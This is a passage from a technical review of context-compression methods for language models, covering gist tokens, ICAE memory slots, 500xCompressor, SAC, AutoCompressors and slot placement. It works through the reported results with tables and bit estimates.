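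πᵢᵀKᵀQx > πⱼᵀKᵀQx + Δ

Here πᵢ is the vector that encodes position i, x is the gist token's vector, and Q and K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. If all the position vectors have the same length and a fixed number of dimensions, they lie on a sphere, and some of them must get closer together as the text gets longer. The scores of two positions whose vectors are a distance δ apart can differ by at most δ‖K‖‖Q‖‖x‖. If the weights and inputs are bounded, this difference falls below Δ for some pair of positions once the text is long enough, and the gist token can't attend to one without also attending to the other.

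The proof doesn't establish how long a text has to be before this matters. But Petrov and colleagues also trained a single Gemma2 layer to average groups of tokens in texts of up to 128, 256 or 512 tokens. When the length varied, the layer learned to do this reliably only when the mask limited each gist token to its own group. Keeping the gist tokens' position numbers fixed helped considerably, which suggests that part of the problem was their changing distance from the tokens being averaged.

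Their replacement, GistPool, moves the activations down a layer, gives the compressor its own weights and spreads the gist tokens through the text. At 10:1, there is a gist token after every ten tokens, and each can attend only to the last five groups of ten. Other researchers have also spread gist tokens through long texts. According to *UniGist* (2025), an earlier study found that gisting is most effective when the gist tokens are placed at regular intervals within fixed-length chunks.

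When Petrov and colleagues spread out the gist tokens and limited their attention, errors on NarrativeQA at 10:1 compression fell from 44.8% with ordinary gisting to 24.6%. Adding separate weights reduced errors to 20.2%, and removing the delay reduced them to 16.4%. On DROP, the same steps reduced errors from 55.6% to 49.2%, then 35.4%, then 34.2%, with separate weights making the biggest difference.

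The limit of five groups seems to matter less than the position of the gist tokens. When Petrov and colleagues let each gist token attend back to the start of the text at 5:1, the loss fell slightly on all three datasets they tried. A gist token may not need a mask to hide the earlier text if it is always next to the words it has to summarise.

GistPool is still far from lossless. At 1:1 compression, its error rate is 30.2% on DROP, against 19.8% with the full text, and 59.6% on FairytaleQA, against 28.2%, although Petrov and colleagues write that it matches the full text almost perfectly. Part of the gap on FairytaleQA may be because half of Gemma2's layers can attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. The second set of weights also doubles the size of the model, although smaller add-on matrices might be enough.

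The training also carries over poorly from one kind of text to another. At 5:1 compression, a GistPool model trained on NarrativeQA got 16.0% of that dataset's questions wrong, while one trained on RACE got 57.6% of them wrong. Averaging, which has no trained compressor, transferred even less well, so much of the problem probably comes from the reader's training.

Ordinary gisting still failed with a larger model. With Gemma2 9B at 2:1 compression, the error rate on RACE was 33.5%, worse than the 24.8% for a model given no passage. GistPool's error rate was 8.2% at 10:1, against 4.4% with the full text. Petrov and colleagues kept the training settings from the smaller model, so better settings might improve the gisting result. Even so, the problem is in training rather than a lack of capacity, because the larger model did worse with a summary than with no passage.

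### High capacity or easy prompts?

The results of Mu and colleagues mostly support the view that a single gist token works on short instructions because they are easy to summarise, rather than because gist tokens hold a lot. Using two or five tokens didn't help, as it should have if one had been nearly full. One token therefore had enough room for what the model learned to keep from about 20 tokens of instruction, but the results don't show how much more it could have held.

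A single word couldn't replace the instructions, though. On new instructions, LLaMA-7B kept 91% of the benefit with a gist token and only 16% with a keyword. The keyword was a crude substitute (the news-category instruction became "bu", the start of "Buzz"), but the gist token clearly carried more than a topic label.

The failures on longer texts don't measure capacity either, because gisting failed even with as many gist tokens as words to copy. Length alone may not have been the problem, since the shortest dataset Petrov and colleagues used, Alpaca+, was also the only one made up of instructions. Short passages full of arbitrary facts would help to separate the effects of length and kind of text. The ferry notice, for example, has only 40 tokens, but someone could ask about the departure time, the skipper or the goose, and a model trained to follow instructions would rarely have needed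 to keep all three.

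## ICAE memory slots: near-perfect copies of ordinary text

Gist tokens failed on long passages even with one gist token per token of text, but nobody had trained them to copy. Ge and colleagues trained the in-context autoencoder (ICAE) to copy text. An unmodified LLaMA-7B can reproduce most ordinary texts of up to 300 tokens word for word from ICAE's 128 memory slots.

### How ICAE learns to copy

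The compressor and the reader are both LLaMA-7B, but the compressor also has LoRA weights, which add the product of two thin matrices to an original weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

In LLaMA-7B, W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 17 million weights. Ge and colleagues give B 128 columns and A 128 rows, so together they have about 1 million weights. They do this for the matrices that produce queries and values in all 32 layers, for a total of about 67 million weights, or 1% of the model.

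The compressor reads a text of L tokens, w₁ to w_L, followed by k memory tokens, which have their own trained embeddings. The output vectors at the memory tokens' positions, m₁ to mₖ, are the memory slots. The default is 128 slots for a text of up to 512 tokens.

The reader receives the slots and then an added token that tells it to reproduce the text. The reconstruction loss is

L_AE = −Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | m₁, …, mₖ, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

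Ge and colleagues thought that a model trained only to copy might not generalize well, so they also train on continuation. The reader gets the slots and has to predict o₁ to o_N, the tokens that came next in the document:

L_LM = −Σᵢ log P(oᵢ | m₁, …, mₖ, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁)

Training minimizes a weighted sum of the two losses, λL_AE + (1 − λ)L_LM, and values of λ between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. It changes only the compressor's added weights and the memory tokens' embeddings. This first stage took 200,000 updates, each on a batch of 256 texts from the Pile, a large public text collection, or about 51 million texts in all.

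The second stage is instruction tuning. Ge and colleagues took 20,000 texts from the Pile and had GPT-4 write 15 prompts and answers for each one. Ten prompts were specific to the text and five were general, such as a request for a summary or a title. With a prompt p and a response r₁ to rₙ, the loss is

L_FT = −Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | m₁, …, mₖ, p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

This again trains only the compressor.

### What 128 slots reproduce

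Ge and colleagues tested copying before instruction tuning. For texts of up to about 300 tokens, BLEU and their exact-match score (the share of the text before the first error) were close to 100%. Both began to fall beyond 400 tokens. At 500 tokens, the median BLEU was still above 0.98, but the median exact match was only about 0.6. A typical 500-token text therefore had its first error after about 300 tokens, and most of what followed was right.

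Copies of long texts were much worse with 64 or 32 slots. Ge and colleagues conclude that the slots had run out of capacity and that compressing text far beyond 4:1 is difficult. That may be true for this compressor, but Kuratov and colleagues recovered far more text from a single vector by adjusting it separately for each text.

ICAE did slightly worse at continuation. The reader's perplexity on the next tokens was 9.01 with 512 tokens of earlier text and 9.50 when 128 slots replaced that text. With only 256 tokens of text it was 9.45, so if the test texts were comparable, the slots were about as useful as half the text they replaced. Similarly, in a test on longer documents, 2,048 slots made from 8,192 tokens in separate pieces worked about as well as 4,096 tokens of text.

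When ICAE had 128 slots for 128 tokens, a length it copies almost perfectly, perplexity still rose from 9.99 to 10.15, so missing text can't explain all of the increase. The decoder seems to make slightly worse use of slots than of words, even when it can reproduce the text from them.

The gap is easier to see after instruction tuning. Ge and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare Llama-2-7b-chat's responses given the slots with its responses given the full text. With 128 slots, GPT-4 preferred the full-text response 45.4% of the time and the slot response 19.6%, with the rest ties. Yet 128 slots had scored a BLEU of 99.5 in the copying test with the base version of the same model. Some of the gap may arise because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers and ICAE's are short. With 256 slots the two were about level, at 22.2% and 22.0%.

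### One restored abstract, line by line

Ge and colleagues print one restored text in full. It is the abstract of a study that compares in-context learning (ICL), in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Three of the abstract's ten sentences came back unchanged. The main changes to the other seven are below.

| Sentence | Original | Restoration | Effect |
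|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pretrained language models | pretrained models | Slightly less specific |
| 4 | explains language models as meta-optimizers | explains how language models as meta-optimizers | Bad grammar, but clear |
| 5 | gradient descent based optimization | gradient descent based on optimization | Relation reversed |
| 7 | supports our understanding | supports our findings | Harmless |
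| 8 | The results prove | The experimental evidence proves | Harmless |
| 8 | ICL behaves similarly to explicit finetuning at the prediction level | ICL behaves like us to the same extent. Prediction at the explicit finetuning level | Nonsense |
| 9 | momentum-based gradient descent algorithm | gradient descent-based momentum gradient algorithm | Technical term scrambled |
| 10 | future model designing | future modeling tasks | Different meaning |

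The loss in sentence 8 is the worst because that sentence reports what the experiments found. The restoration kept most of its important words, including "prediction", "explicit finetuning" and "representation level", but lost how they fit together. The restored sentence would therefore still score well on a test for key terms. A user could learn from sentence 4 that the study treats ICL as a kind of fine-tuning, but not that the experiments supported this.

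The restoration doesn't show whether the slots contained that relation, because once the reader had written "behaves like us", it had to continue from that mistake. The example is also worse than usual for a text of about 200 words, so it illustrates the kinds of error ICAE makes but not how often they occur.

*When Less is More* (2026) measures changes in meaning on a larger scale. It trains compressors of nine sizes on reconstruction and continuation, as ICAE does, with a fixed Llama reader of 8 billion weights. Some test texts contradict common knowledge, such as one in which Einstein was born in France. Other questions test relations, such as who did what to whom. At 4:1 compression, increasing the Qwen3 compressor from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights raised BLEU from 0.95 to 0.97, but accuracy fell from 83% to 74% on the altered facts and from 83% to 69% on the questions about relations.

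In one example with a large compressor, a "blue-banded bee" became a honey bee, and the flower shook pollen onto the bee instead of the other way round. Some wrong answers probably come from the reader model, which can reproduce the text from the slots but is worse at answering questions from them, since a BLEU of 0.97 means nearly all the wording must be recoverable. Such errors may therefore not be a reason to avoid large compressors. Ge and colleagues found that copying improved with model size, but they enlarged the reader along with the compressor and didn't ask questions of this kind.

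### Human memory or good guessing?

Ge and colleagues compare ICAE's errors with those of a person who has memorized a text. They note that it left out "language" and wrote "experimental evidence" instead of "results", and suggest that the model emphasizes or neglects parts of a text according to its own understanding. To explore this, they tested three kinds of 512-token text with 128 slots.

| Text | Loss | BLEU |
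|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.01 | 99.3 |
| Patterned random (each token replaced by the next one in the vocabulary) | 1.63 | 3.5 |
| Completely random | 4.55 | 0.2 |

People also remember sentences better than nonsense, so Ge and colleagues take these results as strong support for the analogy.

A simpler explanation is that the reader, as a language model, favours likely words with or without slots. On ordinary text, the slots only have to correct it where its prediction would be wrong. If a correction is too weak, the reader writes something plausible instead. This explains both the fluent errors and the failure on nonsense without assuming selective memory. It also fits sentence 8 better, since someone who had understood the abstract might rephrase its main finding but wouldn't write that ICL "behaves like us".

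The simpler explanation isn't perfect either, because a reader that was just filling in likely words should have kept "language", an easy guess after "Large pretrained". Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether errors tend to fall on tokens that the reader would get wrong without the slots.

### How much of the random text got through?

The loss suggests that the slots for random text retained some information, although a BLEU of 0.2 makes them look practically empty. Ge and colleagues don't convert the loss into bits, and doing so requires assuming that it is in nats (units based on natural logarithms) per token and that they drew each token uniformly from LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000.

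A token drawn this way carries log₂ 32,000 ≈ 14.97 bits, and no reader can guess it from the tokens before it. A loss of 4.55 nats is 4.55 / ln 2 ≈ 6.56 bits. The slots therefore supplied about 8.4 bits per token:

(14.97 − 6.56) × 512 ≈ 4,300 bits

Ordinary text takes far fewer bits to reproduce than random text. At a perplexity of 9.5, the reader needs log₂ 9.5 ≈ 3.25 bits per token, or roughly 1,700 bits for 512 tokens. The slots that produced a nearly perfect copy therefore had to supply only about 1,700 bits. The slots that produced gibberish supplied more, about 4,300 bits, which is 56% of the information in the random text.

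BLEU did not detect this because it depends on runs of correct tokens. A loss of 4.55 nats is like narrowing each token from 32,000 possibilities to about 95 equally likely ones. That is a lot of information, but guessing among those 95 would get four tokens in a row right about once in 80 million tries.

The assumptions are unconfirmed because the paper doesn't state the unit of the loss or how the tokens were drawn. Training software usually reports loss in nats, and if the loss were in bits, the total would be even higher, at about 5,300. How the tokens were drawn matters more. If Ge and colleagues picked common tokens more often than rare ones, each token carried less information. The slots would still have carried more bits for random text than for ordinary text, unless the choice was as narrow as picking from about 900 equally likely tokens.

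The patterned text suggests that training is part of the problem. Anyone who knew the rule could recover normal text by moving every token back one place in the vocabulary, so the patterned text contains no more information than the original. But without the rule, the model that reads the slots gives nearly every token a low probability, and the slots have to override its predictions repeatedly. Training on ordinary text did little to teach the compressor how to make slots that can do this.

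*Fix the Structural Bottleneck* (2026) tests ICAE's slots without the original reader. It trains a new 158-million-weight decoder from scratch to reconstruct the text from frozen slots at 4:1 compression. The loss was 4.294, which the paper converts to a score of 0.635, where 0 is a uniform guess over the vocabulary and 1 is full recovery. A uniform guess is the right baseline for random tokens but much too easy to beat on ordinary text. By the same formula, a loss of 2.25 nats (a perplexity of 9.5) would score about 0.8. The score is useful for comparing compressors tested with the same decoder, and ICAE scored lower than the paper's new method, but it is a poor measure of how much of the text ICAE kept.

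### Keeping keys and values instead

In *500xCompressor*, Li, Su and Collier kept each slot's keys and values instead of its output vector. They pretrained their compressor only to reconstruct abstracts of scientific papers, then tuned it on questions whose answers appear word for word in an abstract. All the test abstracts came out in 2024, after the Llama-3 reader's training data ended, so the reader couldn't have memorized them.

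The table gives their results for 16 slots. F1 measures word overlap with the correct answer.

| Tokens in the text | BLEU, 500xCompressor | BLEU, ICAE | F1, 500xCompressor | F1, ICAE | F1, full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 99.5 | 81.9 | 60.5 | 58.0 | 64.4 |
| 192 | 96.2 | 55.9 | 47.7 | 44.4 | 61.2 |
| 288 | 80.9 | 38.4 | 35.5 | 33.9 | 56.1 |
| 384 | 53.5 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 28.1 | 52.9 |
| 480 | 32.2 | 29.6 | 32.0 | 29.7 | 44.6 |

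Keys and values gave much better copies, except of the longest texts, but helped far less with answers. At 288 tokens, the BLEU scores for copying differ by 42 points and the F1 scores for answers by less than two. At 192 tokens, 500xCompressor copied almost perfectly but scored 13.5 points lower on questions than the same reader with the full text. Good copying therefore doesn't guarantee good answers. However, the tuning on questions may have changed what the slots held, so the two tests don't necessarily describe the same slots.

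With a single slot, the advantage of keys and values was larger. 500xCompressor averaged an F1 of 29.8 on the abstracts, against 20.8 for ICAE, and 42.3 against 20.4 on five other question sets. Some of those other questions are poor evidence about the slots, though. On TriviaQA, 500xCompressor scored 54.6 with one slot and 43.8 with 16. A model can answer many trivia questions from memory, and Li, Su and Collier report no score for answering without the text.

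ICAE did better in some tests in an earlier version of *500xCompressor*, from 2024, which also includes SQuAD and HotpotQA. With 16 slots, ICAE scored slightly higher on both datasets, and with four it led on HotpotQA by 40.4 to 36.9.

In one of their examples, a small error spoils an answer. A mathematical abstract refers to "a perfect field of positive characteristic". Asked about this, the reader using ICAE's slots answered "a perfect field of positive characteristic zero", which is a contradiction because a field's characteristic is either positive or zero. In another example, the reader using 500xCompressor's slots miscopied "Kato complexes" as "Kato modules" but used the word "complexes" when answering a question, so the right word must have been recoverable from the slots despite the copying error.

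Li, Su and Collier also repeated the patterned-text test. On 96-token texts with 16 slots, BLEU fell from 99.5 to 11.8 for 500xCompressor and from 81.9 to 2.1 for ICAE. 500xCompressor stores many more numbers per slot, but this helped only a little with patterned text.

### Is copying the right thing to train?

If copying and answering are only loosely connected, training a compressor to copy may be wasted effort. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Autoencoding-Free Context Compression for LLMs via Contextual Semantic Anchors* that it can even do harm. Training for reconstruction makes the compressor store every token, including ones that take up a lot of space and that no one will ask about, which leaves less room for the rest.

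They tested this with Llama-3.2-1B on two designs, 500xCompressor and their own SAC. SAC adds no tokens. Instead, it picks a token from the middle of each chunk of text, marks it with a trained vector and keeps its keys and values. After pretraining, they tuned every version on question answering. The table shows average F1 on six question sets of the kinds used in tuning. With the full text, the reader scored 71.5.

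| Design | Pretraining | 5:1 | 15:1 | 51:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500xCompressor | Continuation | 53.2 | 49.8 | 44.5 |
| 500xCompressor | Both | 55.3 | 49.4 | 43.2 |
| SAC | Continuation | 63.6 | 55.0 | 46.4 |
| SAC | Both | 62.0 | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| SAC | Reconstruction | 56.6 | 49.9 | 44.0 |

Training on reconstruction alone gave SAC its worst results, although the copies were almost perfect, with a BLEU of 99.9. Adding reconstruction to continuation also made SAC worse at every compression ratio. For 500xCompressor, adding it helped at 5:1 and hurt slightly at 51:1. That pattern fits the argument that the slots have limited room, because copying everything should do more harm when there are fewer slots. But the differences for 500xCompressor are only a point or two, and they nearly disappear on other kinds of questions.

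Liu and colleagues' second explanation, that the two tasks interfere, is weaker. Their evidence is that, early in training, the weight changes that would improve reconstruction became almost perpendicular to those that would improve continuation. But a small step in a perpendicular direction should leave the other task roughly where it was. If the tasks interfered, the weight changes would point against each other.

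Ge and colleagues found that ICAE does best when pretrained on both reconstruction and continuation. When GPT-4 compared responses, pretraining on both beat continuation alone by 35.1% to 24.9% and reconstruction alone by 36.4% to 28.5%, with many ties. Pretraining at all mattered much more than the choice of objective, since ICAE pretrained on both beat a version with no pretraining by 60.4% to 9.5%. In one example, a news story reports that a suspected spy faces up to 30 years in prison. The pretrained version got this right, while the version without pretraining answered three years.

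The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. Ge and colleagues pretrained ICAE on about 51 million examples, compressed at 4:1 and tested many kinds of prompts, including requests to rephrase the text. Liu and colleagues pretrained theirs on only 320,000 examples (20,000 steps on batches of 16) and tested mainly short factual answers. Their ICAE also copied text much less accurately than the original, with a BLEU of 12.0, but that is mostly evidence that ICAE needs a lot of training to copy well. Even with so little training, the reader's perplexity was 4.1 when reproducing the text and 12.4 when continuing it, which suggests that the slots supplied at least 1.5 bits per token.

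Researchers still disagree about which objective to use. *Linear-Time Context Compression with State-Space Encoding* (2026) pretrains on continuation alone, on the grounds that it transfers better to compression. *Cognitive Chunking for Soft Prompts* (2026) gives the two objectives equal weight, and *CCF* (2025) treats low information loss as a precondition for reliable reasoning.

Feldman and Artzi define an ideal compressor as one that leaves the model's response to any prompt unchanged. Those prompts include requests to repeat the text, so their ideal compressor would have to support copying as well as answering questions. With a limited number of slots, the better training objective depends on what people will ask. Liu and colleagues don't report how well their slots trained only on continuation can reproduce a text, so it isn't clear how much copying ability was lost in exchange for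 better answers.

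## Summary vectors and gist tokens carried from segment to segment

An AutoCompressor compresses one segment of a long document into summary vectors, then uses them to help predict the next segment. It is trained only on this prediction and never has to reproduce the text it compressed. Chevalier and colleagues wanted models such as OPT, which can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, to make use of longer texts.

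### How summaries pass down a document

The software splits a document into segments, S₁ to Sₙ, and appends κ summary tokens, usually 50, to each one. The output vectors at those positions are the segment's summary vectors, σᵢ. Later segments receive them as input vectors before their own text.

An earlier design, the Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT), passes on only the latest summary, so a fact from the first segment has to be kept each time the summary is rewritten. An AutoCompressor accumulates summaries, so the fourth segment receives all three earlier summaries, or 150 vectors, and can attend directly to the first one.

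Training minimizes the average next-token loss over the whole document:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(xₜⁱ | x₁ⁱ, …, xₜ₋₁ⁱ, σ₁, …, σᵢ₋₁)

where xₜⁱ is token t of segment i and N is the number of tokens in the document. The tokens x₁ⁱ to xₜ₋₁ⁱ are ordinary text from the current segment. Segments in training range from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, so most tokens have hundreds of tokens of plain text just before them.

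To save memory, training backpropagates through only two compression steps. This assumes that a summary should keep whatever helps with the next segment. Chevalier and colleagues found that limiting backpropagation this way didn't raise perplexity. But facts that matter only several segments later are probably rare, so losing them would hardly affect perplexity, which is averaged over all tokens.

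### Half the benefit of the full text

The table shows the perplexity of a Llama-2-7B AutoCompressor on the last 2,048 tokens of long documents. The plain-text column gives the perplexity of the same base model, trained on the same data to read longer inputs.

| Earlier tokens available | As plain text | As summary vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| 128 | 5.19 | 5.23 |
| 512 | 5.06 | 5.16 |
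| 2,048 | 4.88 | 5.11 |
| 4,096 | 4.80 | 5.08 |
| 6,144 | 4.76 | 5.07 |

With 6,144 earlier tokens, the summary vectors lower perplexity by 0.33, about half the 0.64 reduction from the plain text. The nearest 512 tokens of plain text lower perplexity slightly more than all 150 vectors do.

These differences are small in bits. The vectors save log₂(5.40/5.07) ≈ 0.09 bits per token, or roughly 190 bits over the 2,048-token segment, and the plain text saves about 370 bits. Both totals are approximate because they come from averages over many documents. Without earlier text, the loss is about 2.4 bits per token, and even full access to that text removes only about 7% of it.

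This fits Chevalier and colleagues' explanation of why summary vectors ignore some information. They suspect the training signal is weak because a pretrained model already predicts most tokens well from the plain text in the current segment. The compressor can learn what to keep only from the small part of the loss that earlier text can reduce.

Chevalier and colleagues also varied the number of vectors per segment in the smaller OPT-2.7B. Extra vectors helped a little, but training with them made ordinary prediction worse. After 6,144 compressed tokens, perplexity was 7.00 with 20 vectors, 6.93 with 50 and 7.00 with 100. With no earlier text, it was 7.48 for the 100-vector model and 7.36 for the 20-vector model. Adding the compressed text therefore improved perplexity by 4.9% with 20 vectors, 6.0% with 50 and 6.4% with 100. They suggest that learning to use more vectors may take more training.

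The summaries also worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of text. When OPT-2.7B compressed 2,048 tokens into 50 vectors, perplexity fell by 4.8% on the kinds of text used in training, close to the 5.4% for uncompressed text. On other kinds it fell by 4.2%, compared with 7.0% for uncompressed text. Very distant text added almost nothing. In a version trained on book extracts of up to 30,720 tokens, 14,336 compressed tokens lowered perplexity from 11.86 to 11.21, and twice as many lowered it only to 11.18.

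### Shi Ce, 2005 and Tokyo

An average can't show which details the summary kept, so Chevalier and colleagues also looked at individual tokens. They compressed the first 300 tokens of a document and compared the probability of each of the next 100 tokens with and without the summary.

In a Wikipedia article about Shi Ce, a deaf table tennis player, the tokens that gained most included "Shi" and "Ce", as well as "2005" and "Summer" from "2005 Summer Deaflympics". In a court ruling about insurance fraud, they included parts of the company names Old Security and Family Provider.

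But a name can also become more likely without appearing in the compressed text. In a passage about Japan's telegraph system, "Tokyo" became much more likely, although the compressed part never mentions it. Spanish subtitles about the actor Johnny Galecki made "Jim" and "Parsons", the name of his co-star in *The Big Bang Theory*, more likely. In both cases the summary only had to convey the topic.

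Chevalier and colleagues picked these examples by hand and listed only the tokens that gained most. They also compressed the text by a factor of only about 6, compared with 41 for a full segment. The examples show that summary vectors can retain names and dates, but not how often.

### Compressed examples

In-context learning needs less detail. Chevalier and colleagues compressed each segment of about 750 tokens of labelled examples into 50 vectors, then asked the Llama-2 model to label a new case. On AG News, where the task is to identify a news story's topic, accuracy rose from 63.3% with no examples to 79.6% with 50 vectors and 87.6% with 100. With 750 tokens of uncompressed examples, it was 81.2%.

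"Adapting Language Models to Compress Contexts" reports that summary vectors beat 750 tokens of plain examples on eight of 11 tasks. But that count uses the best of 50, 100 and 150 vectors for each task, and 150 vectors represent three times as much text as the plain examples. When the vectors also represent 750 tokens, they do better on five tasks and worse on six, often by less than the variation between runs.

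Some of the AutoCompressor's improvement over using no examples makes up for accuracy lost in adapting Llama-2. On SST-2, a test of classifying sentences as positive or negative, the original Llama-2 scored 87.2% with no examples and the AutoCompressor scored 67.7%. With 50 summary vectors, the AutoCompressor reached 94.2%, about the same as the original model with 750 tokens of examples (94.5%).

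These tasks are a weak test of how much detail the compressor keeps. To label a news story as sports, the model needs the possible labels and roughly what each one means. The compressor could drop every name and score in the examples without affecting the answer.

### What to store and where to put the slots

AutoCompressors store output vectors and put them at the end of each segment. Gist tokens store keys and values, and later designs spread them through the text. Deng and colleagues compared these choices using the same base model and training data. Take eight words of the ferry notice as a segment, count each as one token, and mark each slot with a square. At 4:1, the two arrangements are:

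- at the end: The ferry to Inverie leaves Mallaig at 7.40 ■ ■
- spread out: The ferry to Inverie ■ leaves Mallaig at 7.40 ■

In the spread-out version, the first slot can't attend to "leaves Mallaig at 7.40", so its position largely determines what it has to summarize. If both slots come at the end, each can attend to all eight words, and the model has to learn how to divide the words between them.

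Deng and colleagues tested three of the four combinations. They left out output vectors spread through a segment, which would be too slow because each vector would have to pass through the whole model before the model could process the next few words.

They trained Llama3.1-8B on 3 billion tokens, using texts of about 16,000 tokens split into segments of 2,048. For each text, they chose a compression ratio at random from 4:1, 8:1, 16:1 and 32:1. Unlike in the original gist mask, the current segment stays visible as plain text, and only earlier segments are compressed into slots.

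The table shows the scores at 4:1. The metric differs from row to row, but higher is always better.

| Task | Full text | Output vectors, at the end | Keys and values, at the end | Keys and values, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented answering | 61.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 60.6 |
| Questions about long documents | 41.6 | 35.2 | 33.9 | 40.3 |
| Learning from many examples | 62.3 | 29.4 | 36.0 | 70.6 |
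| Summarizing | 23.8 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 21.0 |
| Completing code | 66.1 | 59.3 | 57.8 | 63.0 |
| Ranking passages by relevance | 39.9 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 23.4 |
| Synthetic recall | 93.9 | 11.2 | 14.2 | 40.6 |

The position of the slots mattered far more than what they stored. On synthetic recall, where the model has to find one value among many similar ones, storing keys and values instead of output vectors raised the score by three points, and spreading the slots out raised it by another 26.

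The spread-out design almost matched the full text on retrieval-augmented answering but got less than half the full text's score on recall. Deng and colleagues described compression as "near-lossless" on some tasks in their 2024 preprint and changed this to "only slight performance loss" in the published version, though even that depends on the task. Perplexity is a poor indicator of these losses, because on a collection of mathematical texts it differed by only about 0.1 between this design and the full text.

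The score of 60.6 also needs a baseline. Deng and colleagues give no score without documents, but the AutoCompressor-like design, with output vectors at the end, recalled almost nothing and scored between 49 and 50 at every ratio. If 50 is a fair baseline, the spread-out slots kept about 90% of the documents' benefit at 4:1 but only about a quarter at 32:1, where they scored 53.1.

The recall score of 11.2 may have little to do with the slots. The AutoCompressor-like design scored 11.2 at 4:1, 8:1 and 16:1 compression and 11.1 at 32:1, so having eight times as many slots made almost no difference. The last segment, up to an eighth of the text, is still uncompressed when the model answers, and the model may be finding only the values in that segment. StreamingLLM, a method that keeps only the first and most recent tokens, scored 22.8 when it kept a quarter of the text, which supports this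 explanation.

Limited capacity therefore wasn't the main problem when the slots were at the end, because the model got little use from them. The spread-out design did use its slots, and its recall score fell from 40.6 at 4:1 to 26.9 at 8:1, 13.8 at 16:1 and 11.9 at 32:1.

The results vary between models. With Qwen2-7B, the spread-out design scored 15.5 on recall at 4:1, against 81.8 with the full text. With the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 48.8, against 89.1 with the full text.

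### Rebuilding the text behind each slot

Deng and colleagues trained two decoders to reconstruct the tokens that each spread-out slot summarizes, using only that slot. The table shows the percentage of tokens each decoder got right on a collection of books.

| Decoder | 4:1 | 8:1 | 16:1 | 32:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 53.9 | 19.2 | 9.6 | 5.1 |
| Full 8-billion-weight model | 77.3 | 39.9 | 19.3 | 10.0 |

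(In the preprint by Deng and colleagues, the heading of the 16:1 column is misprinted as 10.)

They conclude that the slots are the bottleneck, since copying a few recent tokens should be easy. At 4:1, each slot has 65,536 numbers to store four tokens, so the storage isn't obviously too small. Training may not have taught the model to use that space for exact wording.

The scoring may exaggerate the decline at higher ratios. A model of this size can normally guess far more than a tenth of the words in a novel from the words before them, so the 10.0% score probably comes from free generation, where the model continues from its own output. One early mistake can then spoil the rest of the passage, which affects many more tokens in a 32-token passage than in a four-token one.

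### Starting a new segment

Deng and colleagues name three ways in which the spread-out design fails. One is "lost by the boundary", where the model predicts badly at the start of a segment because all the earlier text is now in slots and there are no plain words to continue from. Perplexity starts high and falls as the segment fills up, whereas with the full text it stays fairly level. Chevalier and colleagues had seen something similar, since plain text helped their models more than summary vectors did at the start of a segment.

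Deng and colleagues tested the effect on answers by cutting prompts to their last k tokens. When k is a multiple of 2,048, the prompt exactly fills its segments, so the answer starts at a segment boundary. The table shows the scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BBH (harder reasoning tasks).

| Tokens of prompt kept | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 49.8 | 57.0 |
| 2,048 (boundary) | 31.9 | 41.3 |
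| 3,072 | 49.1 | 61.6 |
| 4,096 (boundary) | 31.8 | 43.8 |
| 5,120 | 49.7 | 61.5 |

The boundary may not fully explain the drop. The question normally comes at the end of the prompt, so when the prompt exactly fills its segments, the question is probably compressed into slots too. If compression loses a number from a mathematics problem, the model can't solve it, wherever the segment starts. Compressing everything except the question would separate the effect of the boundary from the effect of compressing the question.

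Long answers can also cross a segment boundary. With longer prompts, 4:1 compression lowered the BBH score from 64.8 to 59.2 but had almost no effect on GSM8K. Deng and colleagues suggest that the BBH score fell because reasoning on BBH often runs to several hundred tokens, so the model has to continue from a compressed version of its own earlier steps, and errors build up.

### Facts that don't fit the topic

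Deng and colleagues inserted facts about "special" foods and numbers into sets of documents that were mostly about one person. The table shows the percentage of these facts that the model recalled, separately for those about that person and those about the unrelated "Mr. Tree".

| Inserted fact | 4:1 | 8:1 | 16:1 | 32:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, main subject | 89.8 | 50.7 | 26.0 | 19.6 |
| Food, Mr. Tree | 89.6 | 35.8 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
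| Number, main subject | 84.5 | 69.2 | 26.3 | 17.2 |
| Number, Mr. Tree | 84.4 | 59.0 | 20.9 | 16.6 |

At 4:1 compression, recall was almost the same whomever the fact was about. At 8:1, recall was 15 points lower for Mr. Tree's food than for the main subject's, and 10 points lower for his number. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model prioritizes details that fit the theme when space is limited, and they call the loss of other details "lost if surprise".

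That label is a little misleading, because all the inserted facts are surprising. Nothing in a bishop's biography suggests that his special number is 51681396. The two versions differ only in the name attached to the fact.

The slots may have kept the number but lost the name "Mr. Tree", which would make a question about Mr. Tree's special number hard to answer. The main subject's name, by contrast, appears throughout the documents, so the model can find it in many slots. Asking only what special number the text mentions would help show whether the name or the number was lost.

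At 8:1, numbers did much better than words, at 69.2% against 50.7% for the main subject and 59.0% against 35.8% for Mr. Tree. At 4:1 they did slightly worse, and at higher ratios there was little difference. The 8:1 result is surprising because a random eight-digit number carries about 27 bits, far more than the name of a common dish such as a beef burger. A string of digits may be easier to find among slots full of ordinary prose, but Deng and colleagues didn't test this.

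The compressed model also recalled most of the eight-digit numbers, more than the decoder results would predict. Llama 3's tokenizer splits each number into three tokens. At 8:1, the larger decoder got 39.9% of tokens right, so it would get all three right only about 6% of the time if errors were independent. But the decoder had only one slot to work from, while the model could use all of them, including later slots in the same segment, which can also attend to the number. A poor reconstruction from one slot therefore doesn't show that the compressed text has lost the detail.

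### Identifiers that start well and go wrong

Longer strings failed in another way, which Deng and colleagues call "lost along the way". The table shows their results for 32-digit identifiers.

| Model | First 8 digits right | First 16 right | All 32 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B with slots | 77.3% | 52.5% | 38.2% |
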